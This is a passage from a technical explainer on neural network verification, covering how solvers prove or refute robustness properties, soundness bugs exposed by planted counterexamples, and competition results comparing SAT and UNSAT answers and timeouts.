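
They gave the 206 queries to four solvers with a limit of 100 seconds each. The table converts their percentages into numbers of queries.

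| Solver | Wrong UNSAT answers | Networks concerned |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh (10), vision transformers (19) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
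| PyRAT | 0 | – |

Average pooling replaces a patch of neighbouring values with their mean, tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function, and vision transformers are image networks built on the attention mechanism. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in a library that both use to compute bounds. The library computed them as if neighbouring patches never overlapped or left gaps, and its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how the solver works with an external optimiser, but nobody has found the exact cause.

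The two zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the vision transformers, and they did not answer UNSAT on any ordinary query for the average-pooling and tanh networks, so they had little chance to make a false UNSAT claim. Their results on the plain convolutional networks are stronger evidence, because they proved some ordinary queries UNSAT there and made no false claims on the planted ones.

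The solvers found few of the hidden counterexamples, and none of the 34 in the networks with two convolutional layers. α,β-CROWN had the best average for any type of network, 65% on two networks with sigmoid activations, another smooth S-shaped function. But it found only 4 of the 11 counterexamples in those networks: the only one in the first and three of ten in the second.

A solver can also pass the benchmark with a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. They had to shrink the input ranges and the neuron bounds by at least 26% before either solver gave a wrong UNSAT answer. When they instead made the solvers discard random subproblems, the first wrong answer came at 38% discarded. The 2026 competition uses a newer version of the benchmark, with 60 queries on two networks.

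### What a failed attack is worth

A sound solver cannot answer UNSAT just because an attack failed. Five million attempts per query found no counterexamples for 206 queries that all had them, and no finite list of evaluations can prove UNSAT. Branch and bound can, as Zhang and colleagues explain, because it divides the inputs into finitely many subproblems and can rule out a counterexample in each one.

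Unlike a sound solver, SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs from the inputs it has tried and answers UNSAT if that range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and Ladner and colleagues quote SobolBox's developer as calling these answers "high-confidence but unsound". For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never answers UNSAT.

Failed attacks also affect which queries end up in benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark in the competition removed every query on which PGD found a counterexample with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. This leaves harder queries but removes most of those on which a false UNSAT answer would be easy to expose. Zhou and colleagues recount that in the 2023 competition, Marabou answered UNSAT on the whole benchmark and no other solver could produce a counterexample. The answers later turned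 out to be unsound. To catch such errors, the designers of the CIFAR-100 image benchmark kept some queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total.

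## How do solvers prove that no counterexample exists?

To prove UNSAT, a solver computes a guaranteed limit on how far the network's output can go towards violating the property, and splits the query if that limit is too loose. For the small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) with x between −1 and 1, the solver needs only one split to prove that y never reaches 0.3.

### The proof for the small network

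The upper bound that takes the least computation comes from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. The sum z₁ = x lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output a₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum z₂ = x − 0.2 lies between −1.2 and 0.8, so a₂ lies between 0 and 0.8. The output y = a₁ − a₂ is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which doesn't rule out an output of 0.3. This bound is loose because no input gives both a₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, and a₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.2.

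The triangle relaxation keeps more of the connection between x and the two ReLUs. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces a = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and u. Together the three enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph.

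For the first ReLU the upper line is a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, only a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ x − 0.2 matter, since a large a₂ makes y smaller. So y is at most

(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.2),

which gives the previous section's peak of 0.6 at x = 0.2. That is better than 1 but still above 0.3, so the solver splits on the first ReLU:

- If the ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0 and a₁ = x. Because a₂ ≥ x − 0.2, the output is at most x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2.
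- If it is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0. Because a₂ ≥ 0, the output is at most 0.

Both limits are below 0.3 and every allowed input belongs to one of the two cases, so the query is UNSAT. The solver did not need to split the second ReLU, so it checked two subproblems instead of four activation patterns.

### Why every branch has to close

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that a query is SAT if and only if at least one of its subproblems is SAT. The solver can therefore stop as soon as it finds one real violation, but to prove a query UNSAT it must show that every leaf of the tree, meaning every subproblem that needs no further split, is UNSAT. A query with k unstable ReLUs can have 2ᵏ leaves, but the number the solver needs depends largely on the bounds.

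Tight bounds let the solver close branches early, as in the small network. They also turn unstable ReLUs into stable ones, which the solver never has to split. In the branch with x ≤ 0, for example, z₂ is at most −0.2, so the second ReLU is stable and inactive. Each ReLU that becomes stable halves the maximum number of leaves. Thirty unstable ReLUs allow more than a billion leaves, but if tighter bounds stabilise ten of them, the maximum falls to about a million.

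This also means that two networks computing the same function can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so its ReLU is stable and simply outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

equals z as well, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The competition has a benchmark built on this kind of rewriting, Relusplitter, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 problems.

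Tighter bounds take longer to compute, though. A solver can work through a few slow subproblems or many fast ones, and the main families of solvers differ in which they do.

### Simplex with delayed splitting

Reluplex and Marabou build on the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and changes a few at a time until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex also repairs ReLUs whose input and output don't match.

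On the small network, a run could start with x, y and both ReLU outputs at 0. The negated property requires y ≥ 0.3, so the solver raises the first ReLU's output, a₁, to 0.3. That output no longer matches the ReLU's input, which is still 0, so the solver moves x to 0.3. This makes z₂ = 0.1, so a₂ has to rise to 0.1, and y falls to 0.2. The solver then raises a₁ to 0.4 and the steps repeat, with x rising by 0.1 each time and y always ending at 0.2.

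After several failed repairs, the solver splits on the ReLU. In the active branch, simplex detects a contradiction among the linear constraints a₁ = x, a₂ ≥ x − 0.2 and a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.3. It detects a contradiction in the inactive branch in the same way.

Delaying the split makes the method efficient in practice because many ReLUs never need one, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). However, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that Reluplex and another early solver, Planet, gave up some of the techniques that make ordinary SMT solvers fast. Both moved the choice between active and inactive from the logical part of the solver to the arithmetic part, where the solver could no longer learn general rules from its failures.

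### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer solver uses the switch d from the first section, 1 for active and 0 for inactive. For a ReLU with general bounds l and u, the four constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Practitioners call these big-M constraints, after the large constant M that often stands in for u and −l. The solver first lets d take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. Eliminating d from the last two inequalities gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), so this relaxation is exactly the triangle. On the small network it gives 0.6 again, with the first switch at 0.6. The solver then branches by setting that switch to 1 or 0, which produces the two subproblems from the hand proof.

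Setting M = 100 for every ReLU would keep the encoding correct, but the bounds would be much looser. The upper line for the first ReLU would become a₁ ≤ (x + 100)/2, and the first bound on y would be 50.1 instead of 0.6. When α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, it therefore first computes tight bounds on the hidden neurons with its own method, as Ladner and colleagues describe. *SART* (2026) aims to save work in another way, by using fewer switches.

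### Splitting the inputs

A solver can split an input's range instead of a ReLU. Smaller ranges give tighter bounds on every neuron, and the method works for any activation function.

Suppose a solver uses only interval arithmetic on the small network and keeps halving the range of x. It proves the property at once for the piece from −1 to 0, and soon after for the piece from 0 to 0.25. Above 0.25, the bound on y is 0.2 plus the width of the piece, so each piece has to be narrower than 0.1. Halving gives pieces of width 0.0625 there, and the finished proof has 14 pieces. If the property were y < 0.21 instead, the same solver would need 106 pieces, because the true maximum of y is 0.2, only 0.01 below the limit. With the triangle relaxation, two pieces are enough for either property.

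Input splitting scales poorly with the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the number of boxes has 925 digits. Solvers don't have to halve every input, but with so many inputs, each cut barely changes the bounds. PyRAT, which took third place in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

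### Optimised linear bounds on graphics cards

α,β-CROWN, the most successful solver in recent competitions, mostly avoids linear programs. It computes a somewhat weaker bound for each subproblem, but it uses matrix operations that a graphics card can carry out for many subproblems at once.

To bound the output from above, it works backwards from the last layer. At each ReLU it substitutes a single straight line. A ReLU that raises the output gets the upper line of its triangle, and one that lowers the output gets a line below its graph. When the substitution reaches the inputs, the result is one linear function A·x + c that is never below the true output. Its maximum over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε takes one more formula:

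A·x̂ + |A|·ε + c.

The lines depend on each ReLU's bounds l and u, so the solver must bound the earlier layers first. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a version that first bounds every layer with interval arithmetic, then tightens these bounds one layer at a time with the backward pass.

The α in the solver's name is the slope of the lower line. Any line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, so the solver is free to choose. For the small network the bound is

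y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.2).

| α | Largest value of the bound for x between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 |

DeepPoly, an older method, allows only slopes of 0 or 1, and neither beats interval arithmetic in this example. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. At α = 0.5, it matches the triangle's bound of 0.6 without solving a linear program. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop the descent any time without risking a false UNSAT.

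The β handles splits. Suppose the solver splits on the second ReLU first. In the inactive branch, a₂ = 0 and x ≤ 0.2, and the backward pass gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1, but only at x = 1, which isn't in the branch. Keeping the input box as it is, the solver adds a multiple of the split constraint:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(0.2 − x), with β ≥ 0.

Inside the branch, 0.2 − x is never negative, so the inequality stays true for every β. Outside the branch, the added term is negative and lowers the bound. The best choice, β = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.6. The solver finds β and the slopes together by gradient descent.

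But 0.6 doesn't close the branch, and the active branch also stays open at 0.6. The solver then has to split the first ReLU in both branches, and the tree grows to seven subproblems, counting the original query. Starting with the first ReLU took only three. Solvers therefore score the unstable ReLUs before each split. BaBSR, a common scoring method, gives the highest scores to ReLUs whose split is likely to tighten the final bound most. The scores are estimates, so the solver can still choose badly, and on an UNSAT query it has to solve every extra subproblem that a bad choice creates.

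### Clipping

Both branches stop at 0.6 because the solver still uses l = −1 and u = 1 for the first ReLU, although the split has ruled out part of that range. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing versions of β-CROWN compute the bounds on hidden neurons once at the start and don't update them. There are far more hidden neurons than outputs, so recomputing all their bounds after every split would take too long. In a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

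Their method instead uses each split to shrink the input box. In the inactive branch, x ≤ 0.2 cuts the range of x to −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2. The first ReLU's upper line drops to (x + 1)/6, so y is at most 0.2 and the branch closes. In the active branch, the range becomes 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first ReLU is stable, and y is exactly 0.2. The tree again has three subproblems, so choosing the "wrong" ReLU no longer does any harm.

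With several inputs, a split usually cuts the input box at an angle. For example, if two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the split adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, then x₁ can be at most 0 because x₂ is at least −1. By the same reasoning, x₂ can be at most 0. Relaxed clipping keeps the smallest box around the remaining region, which here runs from −1 to 0 for both inputs. The solver then reuses its linear functions for the hidden neurons and evaluates them over the smaller box. In the network with three hidden layers, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

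The box still contains inputs that the constraint forbids. For a neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ + 1, relaxed clipping gives an upper bound of 1, at the forbidden corner (0, 0). Complete clipping bounds the neuron over the exact region and gets 0, which shows that the ReLU is inactive. With a single constraint, the solver optimises over one multiplier and can find the exact answer by sorting the points where the slope changes.

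When there are several constraints, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues adjust one multiplier at a time. The result is sound but can be looser than the exact bound. *Fit-LRP* (2026) aims to reduce this looseness for the final output bound. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card, while a commercial linear-programming solver, which they stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

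When the solver splits inputs, bound propagation supplies another constraint without extra computation. In the small network, the plain bound y ≤ (x + 1)/2 means that y can reach 0.3 only if x ≥ −0.4, so the solver can discard all smaller values of x. On the remaining range, the first ReLU's upper line is (x + 0.4)/1.4, which reaches 0.3 only if x ≥ 0.02. For those values of x, the first ReLU is stable and y is at most 0.2, so two rounds of this clipping prove the property without any split.

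On three competition benchmarks that solvers usually attack by splitting inputs, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by about half or more:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| nn4sys (networks inside computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |

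(The relaxed figures are for the version that clips after each split instead of before it.)

Fewer subproblems don't always mean less time. On nn4sys, complete clipping needed slightly fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2,846 seconds instead of 1,166, because each one took longer. On lsnc, it reduced the number of subproblems twelvefold but was only modestly faster, at 84 seconds against 98.

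The extra computation saved more time on harder queries. One task was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor stable. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days. With relaxed clipping, it needed about 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping, about 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger set of starting states, only the run with complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

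### Learning from closed branches

Basic branch and bound does not record why a branch closed, so if the same contradiction turns up in another part of the tree, the solver has to find it again. SMT solvers avoid this by learning conflict clauses, and Duong and colleagues brought the technique to neural networks with their solver NeuralSAT.

NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is active. A logical search assigns these variables one by one, and a second component checks each partial assignment with bound propagation and linear programming. If an assignment fails the check, the solver works out which variable values caused the failure and stores a clause forbidding that combination.

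Duong and colleagues trace a run on a network with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2:

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1.

The property is that the output x₅ is never positive. The first bound, x₅ ≤ 1, is too loose to prove this, so NeuralSAT tries making x₄ inactive. The bound drops to −1, which rules out a violation, so the solver learns the clause "x₄ is active". With x₄ active, the bounds still allow x₅ to reach 0.5, but they also show that x₃ is at least 0.5, so its ReLU must be active too and needs no split. With both ReLUs active, the constraints have no solution, and the solver returns UNSAT.

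The clauses save nothing in a run this small, but they help in larger trees. Suppose a network has 20 unstable ReLUs and a branch closes after the solver has fixed ten of them. That branch covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation patterns. A clause that forbids all ten choices together excludes only those patterns, which the solver would not have revisited anyway. If the analysis shows that two of the ten choices were enough to close the branch, the clause can forbid just that pair, which excludes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns. Whenever the solver later makes one of the two choices, the clause rules out the other, and the solver doesn't need to compute any bounds to do so.

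How much clause learning helps therefore depends on how well the analysis shortens the clauses. *PICID* derives the clauses from the proof that a branch is UNSAT (a later section covers these proofs), so it can leave out choices that the proof doesn't use.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search periodically. It erases its choices but keeps the learned clauses, so it can try the ReLUs in a different order without repeating combinations it has already ruled out. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on one hard benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026.

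Solvers can also share clauses. In *DeepCDCL* (2024), several solver threads work on the same query and add the clauses they learn to a common pool. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) carries clauses over from one query to the next. Reusing them is sound if both queries concern the same network and the new one allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. For example, a user looking for the largest safe perturbation of an image might start with a large ε and reduce it step by step. Every combination of ReLU states that was impossible for the large ε remains impossible for a smaller one.

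### Constraints that link several ReLUs

No choice of lines could have brought the first bound on the small network below 0.6, because the point x = 0.2, a₁ = 0.6, a₂ = 0 satisfies both triangles, even though the real network has a₁ = 0.2 at x = 0.2. Each triangle is the smallest convex region for its own ReLU, so no relaxation that treats the ReLUs one at a time can do better with the same l and u.

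Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for image classifiers. These bounds were not much better than those from methods that need less computation, and a wide gap remained between what the solvers could prove and what attacks could break. This is why faster or better-tuned single-ReLU bounds can't replace splitting.

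A constraint that involves both ReLUs gets past the barrier. Once x exceeds 0.2, the two outputs rise together, so every input satisfies

a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.2.

Adding this one inequality lowers the bound on y from 0.6 to 0.2 and proves the property without a split. Neither triangle implies it, because it concerns the difference between two neurons. Some equivalence checkers also bound such differences directly.

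Such inequalities are hard to find in a large network. The exact convex region for a group of k ReLUs has to cover up to 2ᵏ activation patterns, so solvers keep the groups small and approximate the region. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes solvers that encode the whole problem with tight constraints of this kind from solvers that split it into many subproblems with fast but imprecise bounds. The paper's solver, MN-BaB, uses multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound.

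GCP-CROWN uses cutting planes from mixed-integer programming, where general-purpose solvers have long generated them. Cutting planes are inequalities that remove fractional solutions of the relaxation without removing any solutions of the original problem. GCP-CROWN uses multipliers to add them to bound propagation, much as β-CROWN does with split constraints.

BICCOS obtains cuts from the branches it has already closed. If a branch closed after the solver fixed the ReLUs in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, then any counterexample must differ from at least one of those choices. In terms of the switches, this means

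(sum of d over P) − (sum of d over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. If ReLUs 1 and 2 were active and ReLU 3 was inactive, the cut is d₁ + d₂ − d₃ ≤ 1. It contains the same information as a conflict clause, but a solver can use it earlier. The clause has no effect until the search has fixed two of the three ReLUs. The cut already forbids fractional values such as d₁ = d₂ = 0.9 and d₃ = 0.1, so it can tighten the bounds in branches where the solver has split none of them.

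Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran β-CROWN and BICCOS with and without clipping on the same hardware. The table gives the number of queries on which each combination proved the property, for four image benchmarks that need ReLU splitting.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
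| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped most on oval22, which has small networks, and clipping helped more than cuts on the two benchmarks with the largest networks. The two techniques also work well together, since BICCOS with clipping proved the most queries on all four benchmarks. Still, 37 of the 168 cifar100 queries that might hold remained unproved.

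Clipping helped less on vision transformers, whose attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. It raised the share of proven queries from 59% to 61%, while the upper limit was 100%.

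## How much longer do UNSAT answers take, and what does a timeout mean?

In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, the minimal solver that runs an attack, computes bounds and never splits, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple returned 1,007 SAT and 544 UNSAT answers on the main set of benchmarks, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. A simple attack was enough for most SAT queries, but most UNSAT queries needed something stronger than a single round of bounds.

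The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and has correct answers on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN gave 1,087 SAT and 1,607 UNSAT answers. SuperSimple gave 93% as many SAT answers and 34% as many UNSAT answers. Two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples come from one benchmark, safeNLP, in which small networks classify sentences. Without safeNLP, the percentages are 81% and 32%.

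The totals are also less reliable for UNSAT than for SAT. For most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, so an UNSAT answer counts as correct unless another solver produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox gets credit for 204 UNSAT answers, although its developer calls them unsound. ACT, a solver from the University of New South Wales, answered UNSAT on all 200 vision transformer queries and received full points, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark it proved only 35 queries to α,β-CROWN's 127. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the queries on which a standard attack finds a counterexample, which makes a wrong UNSAT answer harder to catch.

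### Which queries get into a benchmark

Many benchmark designers filter their queries, and this can itself create an asymmetry between proofs and counterexamples. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed every query that plain bound propagation could prove but kept some with known counterexamples. SuperSimple refuted 33 queries there, as many as the winner, and proved none, but the designers had already removed the queries it is good at proving.

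Other designers filtered in the opposite direction. The ml4acopf benchmark checks networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers adjusted the perturbation size and error tolerance by testing whether a simple PGD attack could easily find a violation. α,β-CROWN proved 62 queries and found six counterexamples. SuperSimple proved 17 of those 62 queries and found none of the counterexamples.

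Unanswered queries are another problem, because we don't know how many of their properties hold. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 queries, refuted 33 and left 40 open. If all 40 open properties hold, it proved 76% of the properties that hold and found every violation. If all 40 fail, it proved every property that holds but found only 45% of the violations.

Using only the benchmarks that α,β-CROWN answered completely avoids this problem. SuperSimple scored on nine of them. The table leaves out SAT ReLU, where some of SuperSimple's answers were wrong.

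| Benchmark | Counterexamples found by SuperSimple | Properties proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 38 of 47 | 54 of 139 |
| cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| dist_shift (distorted digits) | 8 of 8 | 53 of 64 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 1 of 1 | 14 of 59 |
| malbeware (malware detection) | 29 of 29 | 120 of 121 |
| nn4sys (networks inside computer systems) | no violations | 26 of 194 |
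| relusplitter (rewritten networks) | 24 of 24 | 28 of 96 |
| safeNLP | 662 of 662 | 161 of 418 |
| Total | 768 of 777 (99%) | 456 of 1,097 (42%) |

The safeNLP row is the most informative because its 1,080 queries are a random sample, not filtered by difficulty. SuperSimple found every violation and proved 39% of the rest. On malbeware, by contrast, simple bounds proved almost everything, so UNSAT queries aren't always hard.

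The SAT and UNSAT columns still describe different queries. No experiment can avoid this, because each query has only one answer.

### The SAT ReLU results

SAT ReLU, with its 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas from one generator, comes closest to a balanced test.

| Solver | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsatisfiable formulas solved | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
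| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |

The top four solvers show no asymmetry between SAT and UNSAT in the number of answers. The weaker solvers show an extreme asymmetry, although SobolBox gives no UNSAT answers on binary problems by design.

However, the satisfiable formulas may simply be easier. The number of clauses varies between one and five per variable, and random formulas with few clauses usually have a great many satisfying assignments. With 100 variables and 100 clauses, a random formula has about 2 × 10²⁴ satisfying assignments on average. With 500 clauses, the average is about 13, and most formulas have none.

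SuperSimple's 31 proofs are suspicious, because none of them can be genuine if the benchmark's networks follow the encoding from the second section. In that encoding, setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause look true, and the relaxation allows every tent to be zero there. So without splitting, valid bounds can't rule out a violation for any formula.

Rounding is a plausible explanation. The largest possible value of y₁ is exactly 1, and the query requires y₁ ≥ 1, so a computed upper bound of 0.9999999 would produce an UNSAT answer. On unsatisfiable formulas this answer happens to be right. The same error on satisfiable formulas would explain the 14 penalised answers. Leaving out this benchmark changes SuperSimple's overall shares only slightly, to 94% of the winner's SAT answers and 33% of its UNSAT answers.

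### Running times by answer

SAT and UNSAT queries take different amounts of time, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the solver. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-place solver, in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table gives approximate median times for the queries each solver answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Solver | SAT | UNSAT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
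| ACAS Xu | Vibecheck | 1.2 s | 3.5 s | 3 |
| ACAS Xu | NNV | 7.3 s | 18 s | 2.5 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.05 s | 11.5 s | 230 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vibecheck | 2 s | 22 s | 11 |

NeuralSAT's fastest ACAS Xu proof took 11.1 seconds, and most of the others took only slightly longer. α,β-CROWN proved some of the same queries in 0.3 seconds. NeuralSAT probably goes through some fixed stage before it gives any UNSAT answer, so its ratio of 230 does not mean that the proofs were 230 times as hard.

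SuperSimple's times make such stages easier to see. On ACAS Xu, its proofs took either about 6.5 or about 9.6 seconds, and none of its counterexamples took longer than 6.13 seconds. The attack apparently runs for about six seconds before stopping. The first round of bounds then takes a fraction of a second, and the second round, with optimised slopes, takes about three seconds more. On an easy UNSAT query, the solver therefore spends most of its time on an attack that cannot succeed.

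On hard queries, the proof itself takes longer than finding a counterexample. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN found 11 counterexamples, each within 56 seconds. Three of its proofs for one network took 181, 298 and 481 seconds.

Any such ratio also goes out of date quickly. When Katz and colleagues first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, query times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three solvers answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN found each of the 47 counterexamples in at most 0.51 seconds, while one of its slower proofs took 12.9 seconds.

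### Solvers that are better at proving

Some solvers do better on UNSAT queries than on SAT queries. On ACAS Xu, the solvers NeuralSAT and nnenum each proved all 139 properties that hold but found only 44 of the 47 violations. α,β-CROWN found the three that NeuralSAT missed in about half a second each.

Three queries are not much evidence, but other benchmarks have larger reversals:

| Benchmark | Solver | Share of provable queries proved | Share of violations found |
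|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | CORA | 45 of 45 | 0 of 17 |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | CORA | 90 of 93 | 0 of 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNV | 93 of 127 | 12 of 33 |
| SoundnessBench | PyRAT | 14 of 14 | 7 of 45 |

(The totals for CIFAR-100 and SoundnessBench are what α,β-CROWN proved and refuted.)

In most of these cases, the likely cause is a weak attack. NNV relies on sampling, which rarely finds a violation when an image has 3,072 inputs. On Collins RUL, eight other solvers found all 17 violations, often in less than a second. SoundnessBench is different because its counterexamples are deliberately hidden. There, CORA proved 14 queries and SuperSimple proved 11, and neither refuted any.

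A solver can also have a low SAT count because the competition rejected its counterexamples. Agate has no accepted SAT answers, but on ACAS Xu the organisers rejected 46 of its answers, nearly as many as there are violations. Its developer traced the problem to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT has 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 rejected answers. The sum, 659, is close to the true total of 662 violations, so NeuralSAT probably found nearly all of them but failed to report some correctly.

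### How the radius changes the difficulty

For local robustness, the answer depends on ε, the radius of the allowed changes. If a property holds at one radius, it holds at every smaller one, because the smaller set contains no new inputs. A counterexample likewise remains valid at every larger radius. Each image therefore has a critical radius where the answer switches from UNSAT to SAT.

A third ReLU makes the small network from the earlier sections behave this way:

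y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.7).

Let x lie between −ε and ε, and let the wanted property again be y < 0.3. The output rises to 0.2, stays there until x = 0.7, then rises again and reaches 0.3 at x = 0.8, so the critical radius is 0.8.

| Radius | Answer | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | UNSAT | compute one bound with the triangle relaxation |
| 0.4 to just below 0.8 | UNSAT | split, because the relaxation allows y ≥ 0.3 |
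| 0.8 and above | SAT | find an x of at least 0.8 |

For ε between 0.2 and 0.7, the relaxation's bound is 0.1 + ε/2, so it reaches 0.3 at ε = 0.4, half the critical radius. Above the critical radius, the search gets easier as ε grows, because the share of allowed inputs that are counterexamples rises from 0.6% at ε = 0.81 to 10% at ε = 1. The hard queries are in the middle of the range, on both sides of the critical radius, where the answer switches from UNSAT to SAT.

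This matters when searching for the largest safe radius for an image. The usual method is binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that must contain that radius. The solver therefore tests radii closer and closer to it, where both proofs and counterexamples tend to be hardest to find.

The critical radius also differs between images and networks, so a single ε can be small for one dataset and large for another. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight solvers with default settings on 79 networks from the literature. The tests covered nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, and the main analysis used 0.012, a change of about three brightness levels out of 255. The table shows the queries on ReLU networks that at least one solver in each group answered. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

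| Queries (2,500 per dataset) | SAT | UNSAT | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three solvers on graphics cards | 128 | 2,180 | 192 |
| MNIST, five solvers on ordinary processors | 169 | 1,744 | 587 |
| CIFAR-10, three solvers on graphics cards | 2,262 | 102 | 136 |
| CIFAR-10, five solvers on ordinary processors | 946 | 26 | 1,528 |

On graphics cards, at the same radius of 0.012, 94% of the answers for MNIST were UNSAT, while 96% of those for CIFAR-10 were SAT. One reason is that several of the MNIST networks had been trained to resist much larger changes, of 0.1 or even 0.3. Which answer appears more common in a study can therefore depend on the dataset it uses.

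The labels are imperfect because some solvers don't return counterexamples by default, and König counted those cases as UNSAT. This may partly explain why the slower group has more SAT answers on MNIST than the faster one.

### What a timeout leaves open

When most properties fail, most timeouts can be SAT queries, even if each SAT query is easier than a typical UNSAT one. A timeout therefore doesn't mean that a query is probably UNSAT. On CIFAR-10, the five solvers on ordinary processors left 1,528 queries unanswered. The other group found 2,262 violations, and the five solvers had answered at most 972 of those queries. So at least 1,290 of the 1,528 unanswered queries, or 84%, were SAT.

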